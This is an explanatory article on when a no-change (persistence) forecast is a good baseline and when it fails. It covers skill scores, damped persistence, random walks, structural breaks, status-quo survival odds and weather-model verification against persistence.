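# When assuming the present persists is a good forecasting baseline and when it fails

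## What a no-change forecast is and how it is scored

A no-change forecast predicts that a quantity will keep its latest observed value. *Weather Forecasting*, a university teaching page, gives two examples: if today is sunny and 87 degrees, the forecast for tomorrow is the same, and if two inches of rain fell today, the forecast is for another two inches. Meteorologists call this rule persistence, while economists and business forecasters usually call it the naive or random-walk forecast. Because it needs only one observation and no theory, it is a convenient minimum standard. The Glossary of Meteorology entry on *persistence forecast* notes that meteorologists often measure other methods against it, especially over very short periods.

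A no-change forecast can be hard to beat. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, cites Morlidge's finding that half of the forecasts across a number of businesses did not improve on no change. In the training handout *A General Approach to Weather Forecasting*, Lackmann describes a humid summer air mass under which the temperature fell to 63°F two nights in a row, and expects even the best statistical guidance to have a hard time beating a forecast of 63°F for the third. Lackmann also warns that no-change forecasts are generally not very accurate and get worse with a longer horizon, the time between making a forecast and the moment it refers to.

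### Four ways for things to stay as they are

"The status quo will continue" becomes a forecast only when the forecaster specifies which quantity stays fixed. In a hypothetical town, unemployment has averaged 5% over the long run and was 6, 7, 8 and 9% in the last four quarters. Four forecasters could make different predictions and each claim to assume that nothing changes.

| Baseline | What stays fixed | Next quarter | Four quarters ahead |
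|---|---|---|---|
| No-change forecast (level persistence) | The latest value | 9% | 9% |
| Trend persistence | The recent rate of change | 10% | 13% |
| Damped persistence | The rate of return to the average (here, half the gap closes each quarter) | 7% | 5.25% |
| Historical average | The long-run average | 5% | 5% |

No-change forecasts for a year ahead range from full recovery to a deep slump, so anyone who predicts that the present will persist has to say which forecast they mean.

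Let Y be the latest value, m the long-run average and h the number of periods ahead. Level persistence forecasts Y at every horizon, and the historical average forecasts m. Trend persistence forecasts Y + h × d, where d is the recent change per period. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, estimates d as the average increase from one period to the next and notes that each new forecast line starts from the last observed value. The estimate of d can depend heavily on the window chosen. Over the last four quarters the town's d is one point per quarter, but over twenty years it might be close to zero, which would make trend persistence nearly the same as level persistence.

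Damped persistence forecasts m + r^h × (Y − m), where r is the fraction of the gap between Y and m that survives each period. When r is 1, the forecast is the same as level persistence, and when r is 0, it is the historical average. The table assumes that r is one half, but in practice forecasters estimate it. *Reference Forecasts*, a page in the documentation for the climate-prediction software climpred, ties the speed of decay to the series' autocorrelation, which is its correlation with its own value a given time earlier.

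Meteorologists call the historical average for a particular place and season "climatology." For example, a climatological forecast for New York on July 4 is the average of every July 4 on record. Business forecasters use a related rule for seasonal sales, predicting that next January will be like last January. *Low-hanging fruit* calls this the seasonal naive forecast. Which baseline is most accurate depends on the process behind the series.

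### Measuring error and skill

Forecasters score any of these rules by subtracting each observed value from its forecast and averaging the errors so that positive and negative ones don't cancel. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of the errors, ignoring their signs. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of their squares, so one error of 10 degrees counts as much as a hundred errors of 1 degree.

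JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain, supplies a sample of ten daily temperatures to practise on. The forecasts were 5, 10, 9, 15, 22, 13, 17, 17, 19 and 23°C. The observations were −1, 8, 12, 13, 18, 10, 16, 19, 23 and 24°C. Suppose that the forecaster issued each forecast one day ahead and that the long-run average is 14°C, a figure JWGFVR uses for illustration. The four baselines can then compete with the forecaster on days 3 to 10. (Trend persistence needs two earlier observations, so days 1 and 2 drop out.)

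| Forecast | MSE | MAE | Forecaster's skill against it (MSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecaster | 7.5 | 2.5 | |
| Damped persistence (r = ½) | 20.2 | 3.9 | 0.63 |
| Level persistence | 21.0 | 4.0 | 0.64 |
| Historical average | 30.9 | 4.6 | 0.76 |
| Trend persistence | 54.3 | 5.8 | 0.86 |

The last column holds the skill score, which is 1 minus the forecast's error divided by the baseline's error. Against level persistence the score is 1 − 7.5/21.0 = 0.64, so the forecast's squared error was 64% lower than the baseline's. A score of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means no improvement, and a negative score means the baseline did better.

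Trend persistence comes last in the table mainly because of a single reversal. The temperature rose from 13 to 18°C and then dropped to 10°C, when the trend forecast was 23°C. The next day the trend forecast was 2°C and the observed temperature was 16°C. Those two days account for 84% of the rule's squared error but only 59% of its absolute error. A series that often reverses direction will therefore make trend persistence look much worse under MSE than under MAE. Eight days are far too few to rank the methods, and JWGFVR warns that skill scores can be unstable in small samples.

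Negative scores occur in practice. In *Can We Really Trust Long-Range Weather Forecasts?*, Maillier compared the UK Met Office's winter forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that shapes European winters, with a simple benchmark over 59 winters. The Met Office's MSE was 1.07 and the benchmark's was 0.89, giving a skill of −0.20. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* argues that a perfect score of 1 is often unattainable for probability forecasts, because forecasters cannot control uncertainty about the starting conditions.

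### The same forecast against different baselines

In the temperature table, the forecaster's skill score ranges from 0.63 to 0.86 because the baseline changes from row to row, while the forecasts stay the same. A reported skill score therefore means little until one knows the baseline, and whoever picks the baseline has some influence over the score.

Mittermaier (2007), in *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill*, argued against the habit of scoring weather models relative to random guessing. On this view, it is fairer to test whether an expensive computer model improves on the forecast that "tomorrow will be like today". Persistence is harder to beat because wet days tend to follow wet days, and random guessing doesn't use that pattern. Odak and Pasaric (2014), in *Persistency as a reference in determining rare event forecasting skill*, likewise note that persistence,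 unlike chance, uses information about the current weather.

An invented year of rain forecasts from JWGFVR shows how much the choice of baseline can change a skill score. The forecaster is wrong on 61 days out of 365. Someone who issued the same number of rain forecasts at random would be wrong on about 156 days, so the forecaster's skill against chance is 1 − 61/156 = 0.61. If we assume that "same as yesterday" would have been wrong on 91 days, the same forecasts have a skill against persistence of 1 − 61/91 = 0.33, roughly half as much.

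Persistence is the sterner test, but Mittermaier (2008) cautioned in *The Potential Impact of Using Persistence as a Reference Forecast* that it adds a source of variation. The paper tried both kinds of reference on the Met Office's 2006 forecasts of precipitation, cloud and visibility. Persistence does well in settled weather and badly in changeable weather, so a forecaster's skill score can rise or fall when the forecaster has done nothing differently.

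According to *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, meteorologists generally agree that the most accurate naive method should serve as the standard. That method is often a weighted average of the latest value and the historical average. More than thirty years of literature had already shown that this combination is more accurate than either alone, and the paper describes it as surprising that this finding had so little effect on practice. Damped persistence is such a combination, and it is narrowly the most accurate baseline in the temperature sample.

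A baseline can also be too easy to beat because it is too coarse. Hamill showed that pooling places with different climates can inflate many standard scores and suggest skill where none exists. A forecaster who knows only that deserts are drier than coasts will seem skilled when compared with a single average for the whole map.

### When change is rare

When changes are rare, scoring yes/no forecasts by percentage correct can favor a forecaster who never predicts a change over one who catches most of them. Suppose a change occurs in 5 periods out of 100. A forecaster who always answers "no change" is right 95% of the time but misses all five changes. A second forecaster who catches four of them but also raises eight false alarms is right only 91% of the time.

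In 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of a tornado forecasting experiment. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the pooled figures. Finley made 2,803 forecasts, 100 of them for a tornado. Tornadoes followed 28 of those 100, and another 23 struck where he had forecast none. The remaining 2,680 forecasts were correct predictions of no tornado, so Finley was right 96.6% of the time. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

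Gilbert and the philosopher C. S. Peirce each proposed a better measure. Gilbert counted correct tornado forecasts as a share of all cases in which a tornado was forecast or observed, after subtracting the number of hits expected by chance from both counts. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast correctly and subtracted the share of tornado-free cases in which Finley raised a false alarm. Finley scores 0.216 on Gilbert's measure and 0.523 on Peirce's. Always forecasting "no tornado" scores zero on both. Finley's two scores differ mostly because his 72 false alarms are many relative to his 28 hits but few relative to the 2,752 tornado-free cases.

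A forecast can therefore be more accurate on average but less useful when conditions change. How much this matters depends on the harm done by misses and false alarms. In the example of the five changes, the second forecaster avoids four misses but adds eight false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss does more than twice as much harm as a false alarm. JWGFVR makes the same point with fog at airports, where deliberate over-forecasting may be justified. Its example of a forecast with high quality but little value is clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season.

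Scoring forecasters only on the occasions when something changed is also a mistake, and a common one after a crisis. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 observations and three forecasters. The first made the best possible use of the available information, the second always gave the long-run average, and the third added a large constant to the first one's forecast. Their mean absolute errors were 0.64, 0.80 and 2.51 over all cases, but 1.35, 2.04 and 1.16 over the highest 5% of observations, where the third forecaster ranked first. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that this kind of scoring encourages forecasters to predict extremes, because they take the credit if the extreme arrives and nobody checks if it doesn't.

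The dilemma affects current comparisons of weather models. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested a leading physics-based model and three AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model missed 47% of heat records, and 65% of its heat-record forecasts were false alarms. Aurora, one of the AI models, missed 73%, and 29% of its heat-record forecasts were false alarms. When the researchers scored only the cases in which a record fell, the physics-based model generally came first. When they used a score that also counted false alarms, it came last at longer horizons. For the same reason, judging a forecaster who called a crash requires counting the other crashes that forecaster predicted.

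### Forecasts, baselines, scenarios and preferences

A forecast is a statement of what somebody expects to happen, preferably with a date and a probability. A baseline is a forecast produced by a fixed rule, and the person who computes it need not believe it. A scenario describes a possible future under stated assumptions, and it can be useful for planning even if its author thinks it unlikely.

The same sentence can be a forecast, a baseline or a scenario. Suppose the sentence is "unemployment will stay at 9%" and the rate turns out to be 6%. An economist who offered it as a forecast was wrong by three percentage points. If a statistician computed it as a baseline, nobody was wrong, and the other forecasters had an easy standard to beat that year. If a planner wrote it as a scenario that assumed no large employer would open or close, the 6% counts against the planner only if that assumption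 held.

Scenarios that hold all or part of the present state fixed are easy to mistake for forecasts. Without a probability, they can't be given an overall score. Readers can still check whether the parts the author held fixed stayed the same, and whether the author had reason to expect that.

Status quo bias is a preference for the present state or a reluctance to give it up, which is different from forecasting that the present state will last. A person can intensely dislike 9% unemployment and still forecast that it will persist. Preference may well influence judgement, so that people who like the present overestimate its chances of continuing. But a no-change forecast only repeats the current value, so its accuracy doesn't depend on the motives of people who agree with it.

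The evidence on that record comes in several forms, of unequal weight. Theory can show when no forecast could beat no change, provided that the series follows the assumed process. Archives of issued forecasts show what people predicted before they knew the outcome. In an out-of-sample replay, researchers re-run a model on past data, giving it only the data available at each date, though they usually chose the model knowing what happened later. Contests score a no-change entry and its rivals on the same questions under the same rules. Scenario documents are the hardest to use, since few were written to be scored.

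## When no change is the best forecast in theory

Take a series that fluctuates around a fixed long-run average m with a fixed variance s², such as a city's temperature minus the normal value for the date. Let r be its autocorrelation at the forecast horizon. These quantities determine the mean squared error of three of the four baselines.

A forecast of the historical average, m, is off by the future value's distance from m, so its mean squared error is s². A no-change forecast is off by the difference between two values of the series. Each value contributes a variance of s², and their correlation reduces the total by 2rs², so the mean squared error is 2s²(1 − r). A damped forecast predicts m plus a fraction k of today's gap from m. Its mean squared error is s²(1 − 2kr + k²), which is smallest when k = r, where it equals s²(1 − r²).

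No change therefore beats the historical average only when r exceeds 0.5. The damped forecast is at least as good as both, since each is a special case of it. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (Murphy, 1992) brought this comparison back to meteorologists' attention. *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* (Voyant, Notton and colleagues, 2022) derives the same damping and gives the example of r = 0.7. The best forecast is then 70% of the latest value plus 30% of the average, and its expected squared error is about half the variance, compared with 0.6 times the variance for a no-change forecast.

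Suppose the autocorrelation is 0.9 at one day and shrinks by the same proportion every day, so it is 0.9^h after h days.

| Days ahead | Autocorrelation | No change | Historical average | Damped persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 1.04 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 14 | 0.23 | 1.54 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 1.92 | 1 | 1.00 |

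The last three columns give squared error as a multiple of s². The no-change forecast has a smaller error than the historical average through day 6 and a larger one from day 7. Damping barely reduces the no-change error on day 1, but removes more than a third of it by day 14.

At long horizons the no-change error approaches twice the variance, because today's value and the future value are then unrelated and each adds a departure from the average. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) gives the same limit in terms of the square root of the error, which levels off at √2 times that of the historical average. How fast the error grows depends on the system. *North Atlantic thermohaline circulation predictability in a coupled ocean-atmosphere model* found that, for a slow oscillation in the Atlantic's large-scale currents, the no-change error took 4.4 years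 to reach half the variance. The error of the best forecast, which also used the current rate of change, took 7.2 years to reach that level.

Wind speeds behave much as the formulas predict. After removing the seasonal cycle, Voyant and colleagues found that the root-mean-square error of the no-change forecast was 14% higher than that of damped persistence at one step ahead, 34% higher at five steps and 39% higher at ten, close to the theoretical maximum of 41%.

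### Using the formulas with real data

The threshold of 0.5 applies not only to persistence but to any unbiased forecast that varies as much as the observations do. The squared error of such a forecast is 2s² times one minus its correlation with the outcome. The World Meteorological Organization's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* notes that it therefore needs a correlation above about 0.5 to beat the historical average. The same document never recommends ordinary persistence as a standard for squared-error scores, because it is too easy to beat. It accepts damped persistence for some purposes, but not for seasonal forecasts outside the tropics, where the variability of seasonal averages changes too much from one season to the next.

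Forecasters use damping in practice. Barnston et al. (2010) describe seasonal forecasts in which, outside the tropics, unusual sea surface warmth or coolness fades to 37% of its initial size in three months. If the true autocorrelation fell at the same rate, a no-change forecast would become less accurate than the historical average after about two months.

Damping improves on no change only if the forecaster knows roughly how much to damp. A forecaster who uses k when the right fraction is r adds s²(k − r)² to the error, while a no-change forecaster adds s²(1 − r)². Damping therefore beats no change for any k between 0.2 and 1 when r = 0.6, but only for k between 0.90 and 1 when r = 0.95. For a very persistent series, no change can be the better forecast because there are too few data to estimate r accurately enough.

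Choosing the wrong baseline also produces a larger error when the present is farther from the average. In the hypothetical town of the previous section, unemployment is 9%, the average is 5% and half the gap closes each quarter. The expected rate next quarter is 7%, so the forecasts of 9% and 5% are equally far off. At two quarters the expected rate is 6%, and the historical average is closer. If unemployment had started at 5.2%, the choice of baseline would hardly have mattered.

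For yes/no events, "same as today" is the most accurate simple rule only if each state is more likely than not to continue. Briggs and Ruppert's *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations* (2003) uses rain records from Oklahoma City, where it rained on 27% of days after a wet day and on 19% of days after a dry one. Because the next day was more likely to be dry in both cases, always forecasting a dry day would have been right about 79% of the time, compared with about 70% for "same as today".

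That ranking assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose instead that getting soaked is three times as bad as carrying an umbrella unnecessarily. Forecasting rain is then worthwhile whenever its probability exceeds 25%, which is the case after wet days but not after dry ones. This makes persistence the best simple rule.

### Random walks and market prices

If a series follows a random walk, forecasting no change gives the lowest expected squared error at every horizon. Each value equals the previous one plus a random step that averages zero whatever happened before, so the series has no fixed average to return to. Suppose a price starts at $100 and goes up or down by $1 a day on the toss of a coin. The expected price on any future day is $100, and any other forecast adds the square of its distance from $100 to the expected squared error.

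The no-change forecast can be very inaccurate even when it is the best one available. If v is the variance of a single step, the expected squared error after h steps is hv, so a price that typically moves $1 a day will typically be about $10 from the forecast after 100 days. No method can do better, because the error consists entirely of steps that nobody can predict.

Smoothing doesn't help either, because averaging the last two prices undoes half of the most recent step, which was permanent. This raises the squared error for the next day by a quarter. Castle and Hendry, in *Seeing into the Future* (2019), show that smoothing a random walk can also make the calculated range of uncertainty too narrow. They also compare long-range GDP forecasts from 1990 onwards. A fixed trend line and a model with permanent shocks gave nearly the same central forecast, but the model with permanent shocks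 had a far wider range. Almost all the outcomes up to 2016 fell inside the narrower range, so the wider one was too cautious in that case.

The prices of actively traded assets come close to a random walk. If investors had good reason to expect a $100 share to sell for $110 tomorrow, they would buy it today, and their buying would push the price towards $110 at once. Only unexpected news would then be left to move the price tomorrow, and investors can't tell in advance whether that news will be good or bad.

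The match is only approximate. Investors want a return for holding a risky asset, so share prices tend to drift upwards. Trading costs can leave small predictable patterns in place because exploiting them isn't profitable. Turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days, which makes the size of the next move easier to forecast than its direction. The argument is also weaker where a central bank or government manages the price, which is one reason to check it against the record of exchange rates.

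### When drift overtakes noise

Now suppose the series rises by an average of d per period, with random variation of variance v around that rise. A no-change forecast made h periods ahead misses an average rise of hd, so its expected squared error is hv + (hd)². The noise term, hv, grows in proportion to the horizon, while the drift term, (hd)², grows with the square of the horizon and becomes the larger of the two once h exceeds v/d².

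In *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems*, Hendry (2005) treats these figures as representative of economic data: average growth of 0.6% a quarter, or about 2.5% a year, and an error standard deviation of 1.5%. With these figures, v/d² is 2.25/0.36, or 6.25 quarters.

| Quarters ahead | Error from noise (hv) | Error from drift ((hd)²) | Typical miss, no change | Typical miss if the drift is known |
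|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.36 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 7 | 15.8 | 17.6 | 5.8% | 4.0% |
| 20 | 45 | 144 | 13.7% | 6.7% |
| 40 | 90 | 576 | 25.8% | 9.5% |

For the next quarter, a no-change forecast is almost as accurate as one that uses the true growth rate, but over ten years its typical error is nearly three times as large as that of the forecast using the true rate.

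Share prices are very noisy relative to their drift. If an index gains 0.03% a day on average, with a daily standard deviation of 1%, its expected gain takes about 1,100 trading days, or more than four years, to equal the standard deviation of its total change. No change is therefore a good forecast of a share index for next month but a poor one for the next decade.

In practice the forecaster has to estimate the drift. Averaging the last n changes gives an estimate with variance v/n, which adds h²v/n to the squared error over h periods. Ignoring the drift adds h²d², so the estimate is worth using, at any horizon, when n is larger than v/d². That requires at least seven quarters of history in the growth example and more than four years of daily prices for the share index. A trend drawn through the last few data points will often forecast worse than no trend, even when the series is growing.

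This calculation assumes constant drift over the whole window. A longer window reduces noise but is more likely to include a period when growth was different.

### When the average itself moves

The calculations so far assume that the future resembles the past statistically. Forecasting economists have studied extensively what happens when it doesn't. *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* (Clements and Hendry, 2008) defines forecast failure as forecasts being significantly less accurate than one would expect from the model's fit to past data or from its earlier record. Forecasts of a volatile series can have large errors without failing in this sense.

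Suppose unemployment has averaged 5%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the average then jumps to 8% and stays there. For simplicity, assume each period's deviation from the average is unrelated to the previous one. The table gives the expected squared errors for forecasts one period ahead.

| When the forecaster makes the forecast | No change | Old average |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shift, for a date before it | 2 | 1 |
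| Before the shift, for a date after it | 11 | 10 |
| After the shift | 2 | 10 |

Both forecasts miss the shift itself. Afterwards, the no-change forecast starts from the new level and is unbiased, while the old average remains three points too low. Castle and Hendry write that no known method protects against a shift that comes after the forecast.

In this example, the no-change forecast has one more unit of squared error than the historical average in each calm period. After a shift, it has eight units less per period for as long as the rival forecaster keeps using the old average. If that forecaster takes two periods to notice the shift, the sixteen units avoided offset the extra error from sixteen calm periods. If shifts are rarer than that, or the rival notices faster, the historical average has the lower total error.

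Damped persistence also becomes less accurate after a shift, because it pulls each forecast towards the old average. If the shift has size D, the damped forecast is off by (1 − r)D on average. No change then has a smaller average squared error than damped persistence whenever D is larger than the standard deviation s, whatever the autocorrelation.

Most standard economic models have the same weakness as damped persistence. Clements and Hendry call them equilibrium-correction models, because their forecasts return to a built-in average or long-run relationship. The class includes ordinary regressions and the large models that central banks use. When the equilibrium moves, these models keep forecasting a return to the old one. On this account, the random walk is hard to beat because it has no built-in average to go out of date, not because economies are random walks.

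A modest shift in an economy's long-run averages can ruin forecasts, even though much larger changes that leave those averages fixed can do little harm. Clements and Hendry simulated a two-variable economy and changed all of its intercepts and feedback effects by 30 to 100 times the standard deviation of the random errors, while holding the long-run averages fixed. The series looked almost the same as before. When they moved only the averages, by three standard deviations, the change was obvious.

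Hendry gives a numerical example based on the money held by people and firms in the UK. In the model, holdings close a tenth of the gap to their equilibrium each period. The equilibrium then shifts by half of the money stock. After the shift, every forecast of the next period's growth is wrong by five percentage points, more than three times the model's normal error. Even after holdings have settled at the new level, the model still forecasts a 5% move back towards the old one. Its forecasts of the level far ahead are wrong by 50%. By comparison, a forecast that growth will equal its latest value, which is trend persistence, has a bias of only half a percentage point one period after the shift.

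Using the latest growth rate again adds noise, because that rate includes a random shock that won't recur. The variance from shocks roughly doubles. Hendry likens this to insurance and notes that it is less likely to be worthwhile for high-frequency data, because breaks are rarer per period. Averaging several recent values reduces the added variance. In the unemployment example, averaging two observations from after the shift cut the squared error from 2 to 1.5, and averaging four cut it to 1.25. Castle and Hendry found that using the last four growth rates instead of one markedly narrowed the range of uncertainty, although the forecast then adjusts more slowly to the next shift.

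A model can get the economics right and still forecast worse than no change after a shift. Castle and Hendry warn against judging how true a model is by its forecasts, because a shift can make good and bad models alike forecast badly. Even when no change forecasts better, a government still needs a model of cause and effect to estimate what a tax cut would do.

An unusual value may also be a one-off. If unemployment jumps to 8% because of a data error, the historical average is the better forecast for next month. Ignoring ordinary noise, a no-change forecast is expected to do better than the historical average when the jump is more likely than not to last. A single unusual value often gives a forecaster little basis for estimating that probability, and the simplest remedy is to wait and see whether the next value is unusual too.

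How far back a method looks determines how long a past shift affects it. *SynForecast*, by Sprangers, Challu and colleagues at the forecasting-software company Nixtla (2026), generated monthly series with and without a single jump of three standard deviations and compared forecasts of the final 18 months. A seasonal no-change forecast, which repeats last year's value for the same month, was unaffected unless the jump fell within the last year of data before the forecast. A jump in that year leaves some months at the old level and others at the new one, and the forecast repeats the mixture. An exponential smoothing method, which fits the whole history but can adapt to recent values, handled a jump six months back far better.

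### How long a status quo lasts

Many forecasts of no change concern a condition that either holds or doesn't, such as a government staying in office or a treaty remaining in force. Suppose such a condition has a 5% chance of ending each year and doesn't return. The chance that it survives n years is 0.95^n, which is 51% after 13 years and 49% after 14. No change is therefore the better yes/no forecast for up to 13 years ahead, but not for 14 or more.

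| Yearly chance of ending | First year in which survival is below one half |
|---|---|
| 1% | 69 |
| 2% | 35 |
| 5% | 14 |
| 10% | 7 |
| 20% | 4 |

If a condition has a 5% chance of ending each year, however long it has already lasted, a forecast that it will last one more year is right 95% of the time. Yet the condition will probably end within 14 years. A good record on one-year forecasts is therefore weak evidence for a forecast of no change over decades.

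Scenarios that hold several things fixed are much more likely to fail. If ten conditions each have an independent 5% yearly chance of ending, the chance that all ten survive is 60% after one year and 36% after two. If the conditions tended to end together, all ten would be more likely to survive.

A rising risk shortens the horizon sharply. If the annual chance that the current state ends starts at 5% and increases by one percentage point a year, the probability that it survives falls below one half in year 8. This might describe an aging ruler's hold on power or a debt that becomes harder to refinance each year.

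Uncertainty about the risk has the opposite effect. Suppose the yearly chance that a condition ends is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The average is still 5%, but the condition's chance of surviving stays above one half until year 19, because it would probably last much longer if the risk is 1%. Survival is also evidence that the risk is low. If the condition lasts 14 years, the probability that its yearly risk is 1% rises from 50% to 76%, and the chance that it ends in the following year drops to about 3%.

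At the extreme, a forecaster might know nothing about the risk and treat every yearly survival rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Something that has lasted n years then has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + k + 1) of lasting k more. For a 20-year-old institution, the chance is 81% for another five years and 50% for another 21. The formula is only as reliable as its starting assumption, so a forecaster who knows of an approaching election or an expiry date should use that information instead.

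### What to check before assuming no change

A reader can estimate most of these quantities from past data.

| Check | How to measure it | Result that favors no change |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | Correlate values one horizon apart, after removing season and trend | Above 0.5 to beat the historical average, close to 1 to match damped persistence |
| Drift relative to noise | Divide the variance of the changes (v) by their squared average (d²) | A horizon well below v/d² |
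| Chance of a break | Count breaks in comparable cases, per year observed | Survival to the end of the horizon well above one half |
| A break that has already happened | Compare recent values with the old average | A lasting shift larger than one standard deviation |

The checks can interfere with one another. If half of a sample comes from before the unemployment shift in the earlier example and half from after it, the measured autocorrelation will be about 0.69, even though it is zero within each half. The no-change forecast beats the average of the whole sample, with a squared error of 2 against 3.25, but the average of the second half alone has an error of about 1. Plotting the series before calculating anything is the easiest way to spot such a shift.

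The chance of a future break is the hardest to estimate, because a series may contain only one break or none. Comparable cases help, but the forecaster has to judge which cases are comparable.

A run of forecast errors on the same side can be a sign that a break has already happened. If errors are independent and equally likely to be high or low, four in a row will fall on the same side by chance one time in eight, and eight in a row only one time in 128. After eight in a row, it is usually safer to forecast from recent values than to wait for the old average to return.

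## Weather and hurricane forecasts checked against persistence

Weather services have the best evidence on how far ahead a no-change forecast stays useful. They issue forecasts several times a day, archive them and score them against a baseline that nobody can adjust afterwards. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) keeps an error database that lists individual Atlantic forecasts back to 1970 and matches them to the same two baselines throughout. When a storm changes suddenly and forecasters issue a special update, the NHC still scores the original forecast.

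Weather is also an unusually favorable subject for forecasting. Forecasters know the equations that govern the atmosphere, those equations stay the same from decade to decade, and a hurricane doesn't change course because somebody predicted its path. Economies and elections have none of these advantages, and forecasts about them can change what people do. Beating persistence in weather is therefore weak evidence that anyone can beat it in economics or politics, and it can't show how forecasters would cope if the rules changed.

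### The first hours

When forecasting the next few minutes, a no-change forecast has two advantages over a computer model. It starts from a fresh instrument reading, whereas the model starts from an estimate of the whole atmosphere that is slightly wrong in any one place. It is also more up to date. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) reports that forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs one of the best global models, become available 5.75 to 7 hours after their start time. A thermometer reading from ten minutes ago therefore reflects hours of weather that came after the model's starting point.

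Forecasters can predict rain up to six hours ahead by extrapolating radar images instead of running a physical model. This is a kind of trend persistence, because they assume the rain will keep moving as it has been.

By the next morning, professional forecasts score well above persistence. *The Application of a Simple Method for the Verification of Weather Forecasts* (Lupo and Market, 2002) scored 416 days of National Weather Service forecasts for central Missouri, giving each forecast up to eight points for temperature, wind, cloud and rain combined. The official forecasts averaged 6.5 points for the overnight period and 6.1 for the next day. Repeating the previous day's weather averaged 4.5 and 4.4, and using the historical average scored 3.4 and 3.6.

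In winter the overnight forecasts beat persistence by 2.6 points, but in summer by only 1.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. The forecasters' scores were nearly the same in both seasons, but persistence scored a full point higher in summer, when the weather varied less from day to day.

### From one day to two weeks

*WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) compares the simple baselines and a physical model using the same error measure. It scores forecasts for the whole globe in 2017 and 2018, except for ECMWF's operational forecasts of temperature near the ground, which had usable data only for 2018. The table gives root-mean-square errors in degrees Celsius.

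| Forecast | About 1.5 km up, 3 days | About 1.5 km up, 5 days | Near the ground, 3 days | Near the ground, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.23 | 4.56 | 3.00 | 3.27 |
| Historical average, whole year | 5.51 | 5.51 | 6.07 | 6.07 |
| Historical average, by calendar week | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Linear regression on past weather | 3.19 | 3.44 | 2.39 | 2.60 |
| ECMWF model on a coarse grid | 3.09 | 3.83 | 3.21 | 3.69 |
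| ECMWF operational model | 1.36 | 2.03 | 1.35 | 1.77 |

Assuming no change is about as accurate as using the weekly average somewhere between one and two days ahead, and after that the average is generally better. No change beats the average only when the correlation between today's weather and the future weather is above 0.5, so the correlation falls below that level at about this point. The errors at an altitude of 1.5 km imply a correlation of roughly 0.27 after three days and 0.15 after five. In India, the two baselines become equally accurate a little later, at two to three days, according to *BharatBench* (2024), possibly because temperature and pressure change less from day to day in the tropics.

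Near the ground, a no-change forecast still beats the weekly average at three days. This is probably partly because a no-change forecast made at noon for noon three days later has the daily cycle right, while an average over a whole calendar week mixes noon with midnight. *WeatherBench 2* later avoided this mixing by computing a separate average for each hour and day of the year. Even a small change in how the average is defined can shift when persistence stops being useful.

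At three days, the operational model's error at an altitude of 1.5 km is 68% lower than persistence's and 61% lower than the weekly average's. At five days, it is 55% and 42% lower. Persistence is harder to beat than the weekly average on the first day but easier from about the third, so reporting five-day skill against persistence alone makes the forecast look better than it is.

A weather model with the right equations can still do worse than persistence. When Rasp and colleagues ran the ECMWF model on a grid with cells about 310 km wide, its three-day and five-day forecasts of temperature near the ground were less accurate than assuming no change. Nobody had tuned the model for such a coarse grid, and temperature near the ground depends heavily on hills and coastlines that the grid can't represent.

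For six-hour rainfall three days ahead, the operational model's error was 2.36 mm, slightly worse than the weekly average's 2.32 mm. Squared error penalizes a forecast twice for putting a storm in slightly the wrong place, once where the rain was predicted and once where it fell. An average that predicts light drizzle everywhere avoids both large errors. *WeatherBench 2* therefore scores rain by whether a forecast has the right category (dry, light or heavy). ECMWF's detailed single forecast beats its smoother competitors on that measure but loses to them on squared error.

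AI models have since overtaken the best physical model on many of these measures. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues scored forecasts for 2020 and found that Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast did well against ECMWF's single forecast. For the first three to six days they also had lower errors than the mean of ECMWF's ensemble, a set of 50 forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. After that, the ensemble mean was the most accurate. Averaging has much the same effect as damping, because the mean moves towards the historical average as the 50 forecasts drift apart.

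Developers trained these AI models on decades of past weather instead of programming in the equations of motion. The models can forecast a later year because air still behaves as it did in the training data. Using them means assuming that the rules governing weather persist, which is much safer than assuming that today's temperature will.

Google Research's *WeatherBench 2* scoreboard now compares each model with ECMWF's forecasts instead of with persistence. Good models beat persistence so easily at these horizons that comparing them with it no longer helps to rank them. The AI models' lead does not extend to every kind of forecast, however. *An extension of WeatherBench 2 to binary hydroclimatic forecasts* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasts of unusually hot days, the hottest tenth at each location. The AI models tended to beat ECMWF's single forecast up to three days ahead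 and to fall behind it later, when their forecasts became smoother.

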